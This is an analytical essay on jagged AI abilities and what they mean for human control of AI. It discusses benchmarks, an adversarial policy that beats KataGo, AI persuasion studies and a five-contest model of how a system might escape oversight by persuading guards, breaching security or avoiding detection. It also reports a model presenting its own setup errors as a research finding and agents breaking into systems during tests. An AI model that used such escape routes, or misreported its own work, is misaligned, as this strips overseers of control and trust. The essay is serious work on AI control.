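Psychologists find that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If such trade-offs were the main reason people differ, we would see the opposite. The finding doesn't rule out trade-offs, because people may also differ in their total resources. Rich people, for example, tend to spend more on both houses and cars, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

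### Specialists and generalists in 2026

Chess is still a clear case of specialists winning. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, which joins a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The language model turns the network's analysis of the board into a move and an explanation. An *Elo rating* measures a player's strength based on wins and losses, and a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one.

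| System | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Chess network alone | 2987 |
| Queen (network and language model) | 2697 |
| Language model alone | 514 |

The chess network has an expected score of about 84% against Queen, so putting a general model in charge of the network's judgments weakened the play. The language model alone lost all 32 of its games, but it has only about four billion parameters, so its rating is a poor guide to how well the largest general models play.

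Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its training and network structure for that one task, and it did much better than earlier methods. This shows how much a specialized system can achieve, but the earlier methods were specialized too, so the comparison doesn't show how well a general system with the same resources would have done.

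The contest between specialised and general systems is closer on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The best entry in the 2026 competition, which was built for these games, did better than OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra when Astra used the standard software, but worse than Astra when it used OpenAI's own software. The budgets were very different, and which system won depends on whether specially written software counts as part of a general system.

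General methods have replaced specialised ones in much of machine learning. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once designed separate algorithms for each kind of data, such as handmade features for recognising images. Neural networks replaced these, at first with different designs for images and sequences, and then the transformer took over most tasks. However, this history is about designs, and a model with a general design can still be a specialist, as a transformer trained only on proteins or only on chess would be.

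Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect developers of protein-folding systems to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but still to benefit from training a system on proteins alone.

General models can also write specialist programs. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), language models get an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, and can improve it by studying practice games. The programs then play against one another and against programs written by people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tied for first among the models. A general model that can write or borrow a good specialist program doesn't need the same skill itself, so a comparison that forbids tools may underestimate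 what it can do.

### Words and predictions

Much of the dispute is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. Most people would call such a system general, but Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the word because the system couldn't learn every possible task. Hassabis doesn't claim that a finite system could.

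People's use of the term also changes as AI improves. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*). But he now thinks they still can't learn from experience.

Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, the speed of learning new tasks, can be tested on any one task once someone chooses the level the system must reach. The choice matters because one system might reach a decent level in an hour and never improve, while another takes ten hours and becomes excellent. Ranking systems across tasks also requires weighting the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

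Their claim about specialisation is a prediction that a system which folds both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at folding proteins. But they exempt a general system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different tasks to different parts of its network. With that exception, almost any success by a general system could count as a success for specialisation.

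For a fair test, researchers could train one system on proteins alone and another on proteins and laundry, with the same budget for each. They would define internal specialisation in advance, compare the two systems at proteins, and repeat the experiment with larger budgets. If the second system did as well as the first, they could disable the parts it used most for laundry. If it was still good at proteins, it had probably developed separate specialists inside one network. A large drop in its skill with proteins would show that the two tasks shared abilities.

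The result would matter to an overseer with less money than the developer of the system it oversees. In the earlier example, a specialist built with 70 units would beat a 100-unit generalist at the specialist's own task, by 70 to 60. If that task were spotting harmful actions, the overseer could have the advantage there despite being far behind overall. The specialist would lose to a 200-unit generalist, 70 to 120.

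## How uneven are the abilities of today's strongest AI systems?

How often an overseer could have this kind of advantage depends on how uneven the other system's abilities are. Researchers call an ability profile *jagged* when it is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. The strong general factor in AI benchmarks doesn't rule out a jagged profile.

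Suppose three models score (90, 10), (94, 20) and (98, 30) on two tests. Each 4-point gain on the first test comes with a 10-point gain on the second, so the scores correlate perfectly and a single factor captures all the variance. If a typical person scores (60, 95), all three models are far better than that person on the first test and far worse on the second.

Factor analysis can't detect this because it compares the models only with one another. If every model scored 70 points more on the second test, the correlation would stay the same, even though the best model would then beat people at both. Adding the typical person to the table changes the correlation from 1 to −0.92. Researchers who tried to fit human groups and AI models on one dimension had the same problem with real scores.

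### Two models that tie on the index

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two other tests that month put them far apart, in opposite directions:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work (share of the staff standard met) | 65% | 82% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (share of attempts that succeeded) | 61% | 43% |

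The first row comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The test consists of jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the graders apply the same standard they would to an employee. None of the six models met the standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor.

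In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye found that AI systems generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgment. Discussing an October round of the test, they note that models may meet the easier requirements and fail the harder ones, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that a model can do 82% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models.

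The second row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands by writing and running code. It gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then makes ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

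Loading a washing machine is a slightly unfair example of jaggedness in AI systems. Almost any adult can do it by hand, while AI systems struggle to do it by writing code that moves a robot's fingers, but a person who had to work that way might struggle too.

### Differences by subject

Models with similar overall scores also differ by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the separate mathematics index, but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable's 167.

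Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on the overall index in October. But on a visual reasoning test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, but call it bad at software engineering, one of those fields.

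These are differences between models, and a model can be behind its rivals at something and still be better at it than people. Two results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* allow a rough comparison with people. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Percentages on different tests aren't in the same units, so the 25-point difference means little by itself. But millions of office workers operate computers all day, and very few of them could solve even one of the mathematics problems.

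Time horizons do put different tasks in a common unit, the time they take a person. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the best models of the time had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. METR suspected that poor tools were part of the reason. The two-minute figure is now well out of date, but it shows how large such gaps can be even when models' scores on different tests correlate strongly.

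Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, another test from the firm behind the robot study, asks factual questions and allows a model to decline to answer. In October and November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 4% of the questions it didn't get right. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

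Opus 5.5 ranks above Gemini 4 Argon on Epoch AI's index, so a model that is more capable overall can be much worse in this respect. The rate probably reflects habit as well as ability, because developers can train a model to decline more often without teaching it any new facts.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence *familiar* if it resembles ours and *strange* if it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, because its architecture is very different from a brain's and it didn't evolve to find food and mates. A strange system can be extremely capable and still make mistakes that no person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle.

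Critics of AI often treat such mistakes as proof that a system doesn't really understand anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that image classifiers fooled by tiny changes to a picture were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see.

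The same reasoning counts against enthusiasts, since we may learn much less from a high IQ score about a different kind of mind than about a person. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and recommends testing it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. One of her examples of misleading test results is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its questioners' body language to know when to stop tapping its hoof.

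The one-dimensional view of intelligence is only that a single scale predicts performance on *most* tasks, so it is compatible with a few bizarre failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore go too far when they suggest that, if intelligence were one-dimensional, a single egregious mistake would show that a system was nowhere near our level. A high rate of such failures on tasks that nobody had picked for being hard for AI would count against the view.

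A strange error can also matter a great deal in practice, even if it is weak evidence about general ability. A pharmacist who always confused two particular drugs might be brilliant, but shouldn't work unsupervised.

### Unevenness inside one skill

Performance can be uneven within a single skill too. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried an impossible one. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

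The failures come from a gap in the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training examples probably included none. For the same reason, a test made of random boards would almost never reveal the problem. This model was tiny and was trained on only one game, so we can't infer from its failures how often large models fail. But large models could fail in similar ways wherever their training data include few examples.

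The best-known case is an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program by having it play KataGo repeatedly, rewarding it only for winning. This took at most about a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

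The attacking program won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and beat superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

The attacking program's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points on the Elo scale. Yet human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, and they would have almost no chance against KataGo. Even within Go, then, a system with one rating per player can't predict the winner of all three matchups.

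Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the trick to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against the attacks researchers already knew about, but a newly trained attacker still beat each one, usually with a variation on the same trick. Surprisingly, the third defence did no better, which suggests that the weakness doesn't come from one particular kind of network.

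The attackers had large advantages, however. KataGo didn't learn from its defeats, so the attacking program could lose as many practice games as it needed to. It could also use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Few weaker parties get to practice against an exact copy of a stronger opponent that never adapts. But finding the trick took most of the effort, and once it was found, a person could learn to use it through practice alone.

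### Are the gaps closing?

Some of the best-known weaknesses are shrinking quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robotics benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. This share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now take the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and the model painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five attempts.

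AI systems have made similar gains on other tasks. In six months, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system's work was at least as good as the paid professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test came out, but it was still worse on most of them.

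Software around a model can also make up for a weakness without removing it. In the robot test, models used written notes to carry what they had learned from one attempt to the next. Such notes partly substitute for the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked.

Other gaps seem to be shifting. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining unevenness is no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. When he asked for a website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

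This is one person's experience with a handful of projects, and Mollick wonders whether he failed to explain what he wanted. But his experience matches the results at Epoch AI, where models were also weakest at work that needs judgment. His optimism about made-up facts may not hold for leading models in general, since some of them guess on half or more of the questions they can't answer.

Part of this apparent movement comes from how people choose tests. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That was sensible, but it makes a model's failure to meet the standard on any remaining task less striking than it sounds. If researchers always replace the tasks that AI masters with tasks it can't do, they will always find gaps, even if few remain overall. To measure whether jaggedness is shrinking, they would need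 to choose a broad list of tasks in advance, test people on it too, and keep it unchanged for several years.

They would also need to decide what to measure, because a model's abilities can stay just as uneven even as its weaknesses relative to people disappear. Suppose a model is 30 points above the human level at one task and 20 points below it at another. If it gains 25 points at each task, the gap between them is still 50 points, but the model is now above the human level at both.

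## Which abilities decide whether a system can be controlled?

A system's weaknesses help an overseer only if they affect the tasks that control depends on. The best-known argument that people would lose control of advanced AI is based on what intelligence, as a general advantage, did for humans. It doesn't specify which tasks control depends on.

### The argument from general superiority

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and its successors could leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that machines like this could take control of the future from humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares our position to that of gorillas,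 whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Humans have power over gorillas and chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.
2. A more intelligent party therefore tends to gain power over a less intelligent one.
3. People will build machines that are more intelligent than humans.
4. Those machines will therefore tend to gain power over humans.

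The fourth step works only if intelligence is something like one dimension, because "more intelligent" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Suppose humans gained power over gorillas through language and cooperation, and machines surpass humans at mathematics and programming. We might call both more intelligent, but the machines might lack the advantages that gave humans their power.

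Good's definition avoids this problem because his machine would surpass people in every intellectual activity, but people may also need to control systems that fall far short of that. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom also considers "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in one field and are useless outside it. We can't infer from the comparison with gorillas whether people could control such a system.

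A species can gain power over another without being better at everything. Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can beat them at some video games. Humans gained power over chimpanzees anyway, so the uneven abilities of AI systems are not by themselves a reason to expect people will stay in control.

Greater intelligence isn't always enough for control, either. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the analogy with humans and chimpanzees "pretty compelling", because humans control the future of life on Earth and chimpanzees don't. But chimpanzees are probably cleverer than most of the animals they live among, and they have no such control over leopards, which sometimes eat them.

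AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) makes a related case without mentioning other species. If AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions over to them, and the systems will be able to take over others by manipulating events. This argument hardly depends on intelligence being one dimension, because people could hand over one kind of decision at a time, wherever machines were better, cheaper or faster.

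The main objection AI Impacts lists is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them. For example, a driver who follows a navigation program's route still picks the destination and will notice if the route leads somewhere else. The objection is weaker when the owner can't tell whether the software has done what they wanted.

### Intelligence as many things

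Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Pinker makes a similar complaint. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls the view that intelligence is a single magical substance a "folk idea" that is common among AI researchers and makes no sense in cognitive science.

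Yudkowsky replies in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a mediocre chess player, insists that no single number can describe his play, because some players are better at one tactic and some at another. Another character answers that Elo ratings work because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third too. This doesn't require a single number inside anyone's head. A much stronger player makes better moves in most positions, though not all.

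She also asks Humman whether he is smarter than a squirrel. If no machine could be smarter than a person because intelligence has many dimensions, then no person could be smarter than a squirrel either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is always meaningless, but it doesn't show that the comparison is clear for a system that is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

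Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* replies that human abilities correlate. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72. If the scores follow a normal distribution and two people are picked at random, the one with the higher mathematical score has about a 76% chance of having the higher verbal score too. A lead of three standard deviations in mathematics raises that chance to about 99%. A large enough lead in one ability can therefore make a lead in another nearly certain. But like *g*, this correlation describes people, and may not hold between people and machines.

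The economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea that one machine might suddenly become far more capable than the others. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for having many useful mental abilities, so there is no one place to improve it. In 2011, he compared the idea to somebody discovering a theory of "betterness" and using it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, until they ruled the world. This sounds silly because getting better at many things usually takes many separate improvements.

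Hanson was partly wrong about this, since larger networks and more data have improved many of AI models' abilities at once. But he also doubted that one project could quickly surpass the rest of the world. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are nearly tied, which suggests he has been right so far.

Computer chess gives another reason to doubt a sudden explosion. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out on its blog that chess programs' Elo ratings rose in roughly a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. This is evidence about the speed of progress but not about who would end up in control, since even steady progress took chess programs past every human player.

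Vinding thinks the gap between humans and future machines can't resemble the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because humans went from no symbolic language to an advanced one and from no science to extensive science, and those steps can happen only once. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have a rating of about 3600. Carlsen's rating is therefore much closer to a perfect player's than to a beginner's, which might be 300.

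However, if the perfect player were rated 718 points above Carlsen, his expected score against it would be about 1.6%. A gap can be small compared with the whole range of ability and still decide who wins. Many other skills also have no known ceiling, so we can't say how close people are to the limit.

### Intelligence and power

Another objection is that the argument confuses intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers defining intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent.

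The argument from superiority is therefore ambiguous. If "intelligence" includes the ability to get one's way, more intelligent machines would obviously be more powerful, but we couldn't assume that a model with record scores in mathematics was more intelligent in that sense. If "intelligence" means the abilities that benchmarks test, we can measure it, but we need evidence that it brings power.

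Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Vinding makes the same point about the whole species. A human brain achieves little alone, and human power over other animals grew over thousands of years as people cooperated, shared what they knew and improved on one another's tools.

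A reader of Patel's essay replied in a comment that an AI developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and if the copies share goals, they may cooperate better than people do. An AI could therefore have the numbers and cooperation that a lone human genius lacks. It could also combine a physicist's understanding of technology with a politician's understanding of people, which few humans do.

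The copies would still need computers and electricity, which people now own. They would also share the same weaknesses, so an overseer who learned how to catch one copy might be able to catch all of them. These limits might not last, because the copies could acquire their own resources or become different from one another by learning separately.

### Five contests

It is more useful to think of control as several contests than as one. An overseer and a system may compete at:

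- predicting what the other will do
- persuading people
- hiding deception, or detecting it
- breaking into computers, or securing them
- acquiring and holding resources

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of winning each of these five contests. Its chance of escaping control depends on how many it needs to win, and on whether the results are independent. If they are independent and one win is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. If it needs to win all five, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But if one underlying ability decides all five contests, the system wins either all of them or none, and the chance is 0.1 in both cases. The same calculation works for other odds:

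| Chance of winning each contest | Independent, one win is enough | Independent, all five needed | One ability decides all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.59 | 0.9 |

Separate abilities therefore help the system when it needs only one win, but help the overseer when the system must win every contest. In the bottom row, the overseer is likely to lose each contest but still has a 41% chance of keeping control if the system must win all five.

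The system's chances may also differ from one contest to another. A system with a 50% chance in one contest and no chance in the other four still averages 10%. It escapes 50% of the time if one win is enough, compared with 41% for the system with equal chances, and never escapes if it needs all five. In general, for independent contests with a fixed average, making the chances less equal raises the probability of winning at least one and lowers the probability of winning them all.

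Real cases probably involve some abilities that can substitute for each other and others that are always required. Suppose a system can escape either by persuading a guard or by breaking the computer's security, but must avoid detection in both cases. If each of these three steps has an independent 0.1 chance of success, the system escapes undetected with probability (1 − 0.9²) × 0.1, or 0.019.

An overseer can try to increase the number of contests a system has to win. If two people must approve a dangerous action, and the system has an independent 10% chance of persuading each, it persuades both only 1% of the time. But if any argument that convinces one would convince the other, the chance is still 10%. Repeated attempts also raise the system's chance of success. If each attempt has a 0.00001 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is nearly 10%, provided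 that nobody notices the failures and responds.

*Advanced agent properties*, from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives examples of both arrangements. A system can resist being switched off only if it knows that it runs on a computer with an off switch and can plan across different fields. But a system that could design proteins and go on to build molecular machines might be decisive whatever its other abilities were.

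Arbital also calls general intelligence the most obvious route to acquiring many of these abilities. If that is right, a system that wins one contest will often win the others, and the true figures will be closer to the last column of the table. An overseer who relied on the system needing several wins would then have less protection than expected.

The outcome of a contest also depends on its setting. Arbital argues that people can't foresee everything a more capable system might try in a "rich" domain, one where more thought keeps turning up better options. Human psychology is rich, but noughts and crosses is not, since a person can work through every possible game. An overseer might therefore predict the system better by giving it fewer options, though this would usually make it less useful.

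### Persuasion

Researchers have measured persuasion more directly than most of these contests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table gives the change in their agreement compared with that of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

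| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

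The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional canvasser.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come mainly from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and tied with the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing when claims were false.

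An overseer could impose the same limits on a system's messages, but the system would lose much of its usefulness and still be as persuasive as some of the best human debaters. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Persuasive ability varies between models too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with more than 19,000 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

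In all these studies, participants had agreed to a conversation in which the other party tried to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

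| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely raised the subject. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even on people who did get the message, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

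Covert persuasion therefore involves several contests, because the chatbot has to find an opening, make a convincing case and avoid suspicion. A longer or more forceful argument makes suspicion more likely. People who used the covert chatbot rated its intent to persuade 0.13 standard deviations higher than people who used the ordinary one did, and they were less willing to recommend it. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random user of the covert chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the ordinary one only about 54% of the time. An overseer could detect the manipulation by comparing the ratings of thousands of users, even though a single user could hardly notice it.

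These results are hard to apply directly to control because both experiments measured average opinions about public policy, whereas a system trying to escape its restrictions might need to convince only one person with the right access. That person might also be trained to refuse such requests. An auditor who checks a system's work all day gives it many more chances to persuade than an ordinary user does, so the lack of opportunity that protected most people in the covert experiment wouldn't protect the auditor.

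People also can't count on outdoing AI systems at computer security. Several leading developers confirmed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

### Many narrow services

If dangerous systems need several abilities at once, one solution is never to put them all in the same system. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from a general agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results on some task using bounded resources in bounded time. The kind of agent Drexler wants to avoid instead pursues open-ended goals for as long as it runs.

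*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of one service that models the world, another that plans and a third that makes decisions. Together they could be very capable, though each has limited resources and a short-term goal. The collection could also keep expanding, because one service could develop new ones. Drexler's own example of a safe service that could become superintelligent is language translation.

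Drexler's proposal works best when a system would need to win all five contests to do serious harm. A translation service with no access to money or other computers can't do much harm, however well it translates. The proposal helps less when one win is enough, because a service extremely good at persuasion might be dangerous by itself.

Services might also work together against their overseers. Drexler argues that such collusion would be easy to disrupt, and that competing services could check one another. But he accepts that his approach would reduce but not solve the problem of controlling general agents, and that powerful services could make such agents easier to build.

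The most common reply is that people will build general agents anyway because they are more useful, although Drexler claimed that they offered "no compelling value" over services. Somebody who plans a trip with separate services for searching, scheduling and payment has to pass information between them and decide what to do next, while an agent can do the whole job. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes companies moving towards autonomous general-purpose agents so that users can delegate real actions to them as they would to a human assistant. Developers now sell such agents widely.

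The two can be combined by using a general model in many narrow roles. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had made this much easier than he had expected, and had also made general agents easier to build. A developer can use one model as planner, programmer and checker, and give each copy only the information and permissions it needs.

Using copies of the same model as planner and checker keeps some of the safety of separate services but loses some of their independence. The checker may overlook the faults that the planner tends to produce, and adding more copies as checkers wouldn't help much. The developer could use checkers built from different models, but these might have learned from much of the same text, so it would be important to test how often they miss the same faults.

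## Is there a proof that the less intelligent party must lose control?

Some writers argue that logic or mathematics proves that no arrangement of checkers, permissions or narrow roles could control a sufficiently intelligent system. If they were right, it would hardly matter which contests the system was bad at.

### Deciding whether a program is harmful

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives one such proof, using the theory of what computers can compute. In the paper, a system is *containable* if some strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. That strategy needs a procedure, Harm, which takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether running the program would harm people.

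The program Harm can't exist because it would solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether any program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program T with any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone.
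2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore tell us whether T stops. No procedure can tell us this for every T, so Harm can't exist.

Suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To classify the resulting program, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742. But an engineer who saw the harmful instruction at the end could refuse to run the program. If the conjecture is true, the refusal is unnecessary but still safe, because the program never reaches that instruction.

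An overseer can avoid the theorem in the same way, by running only programs that it has verified as harmless. The theorem implies that this overseer will sometimes refuse harmless programs, but not that it will ever run a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice we must accept a small but positive error rate. In principle, all of those errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

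*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, stresses the difference between arbitrary programs and particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers have proved that a particular operating system works as specified, and they can write programs in ways that make such proofs easier.

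One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples illustrates this. A *busy beaver* is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible, for its number of internal states, before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. They mentioned about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

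Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the point about particular programs and reply that formal proofs work only for very restricted ones, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty, they argue, would need to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. CSER answers that a system could be better than people at everything they routinely do and still be built not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they carry out.

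Both sides have a point. AI agents that write and run their own code are already common, and restricting them to verified code would make them less useful. It is also hard to define "harmful" precisely enough for a proof, and the theorem assumes such a definition exists. But an overseer might only need to verify a much smaller program that controls which of the AI system's actions reach the outside world. Or it could require the system to supply a proof with each plan, since checking a proof can be easier than finding one.

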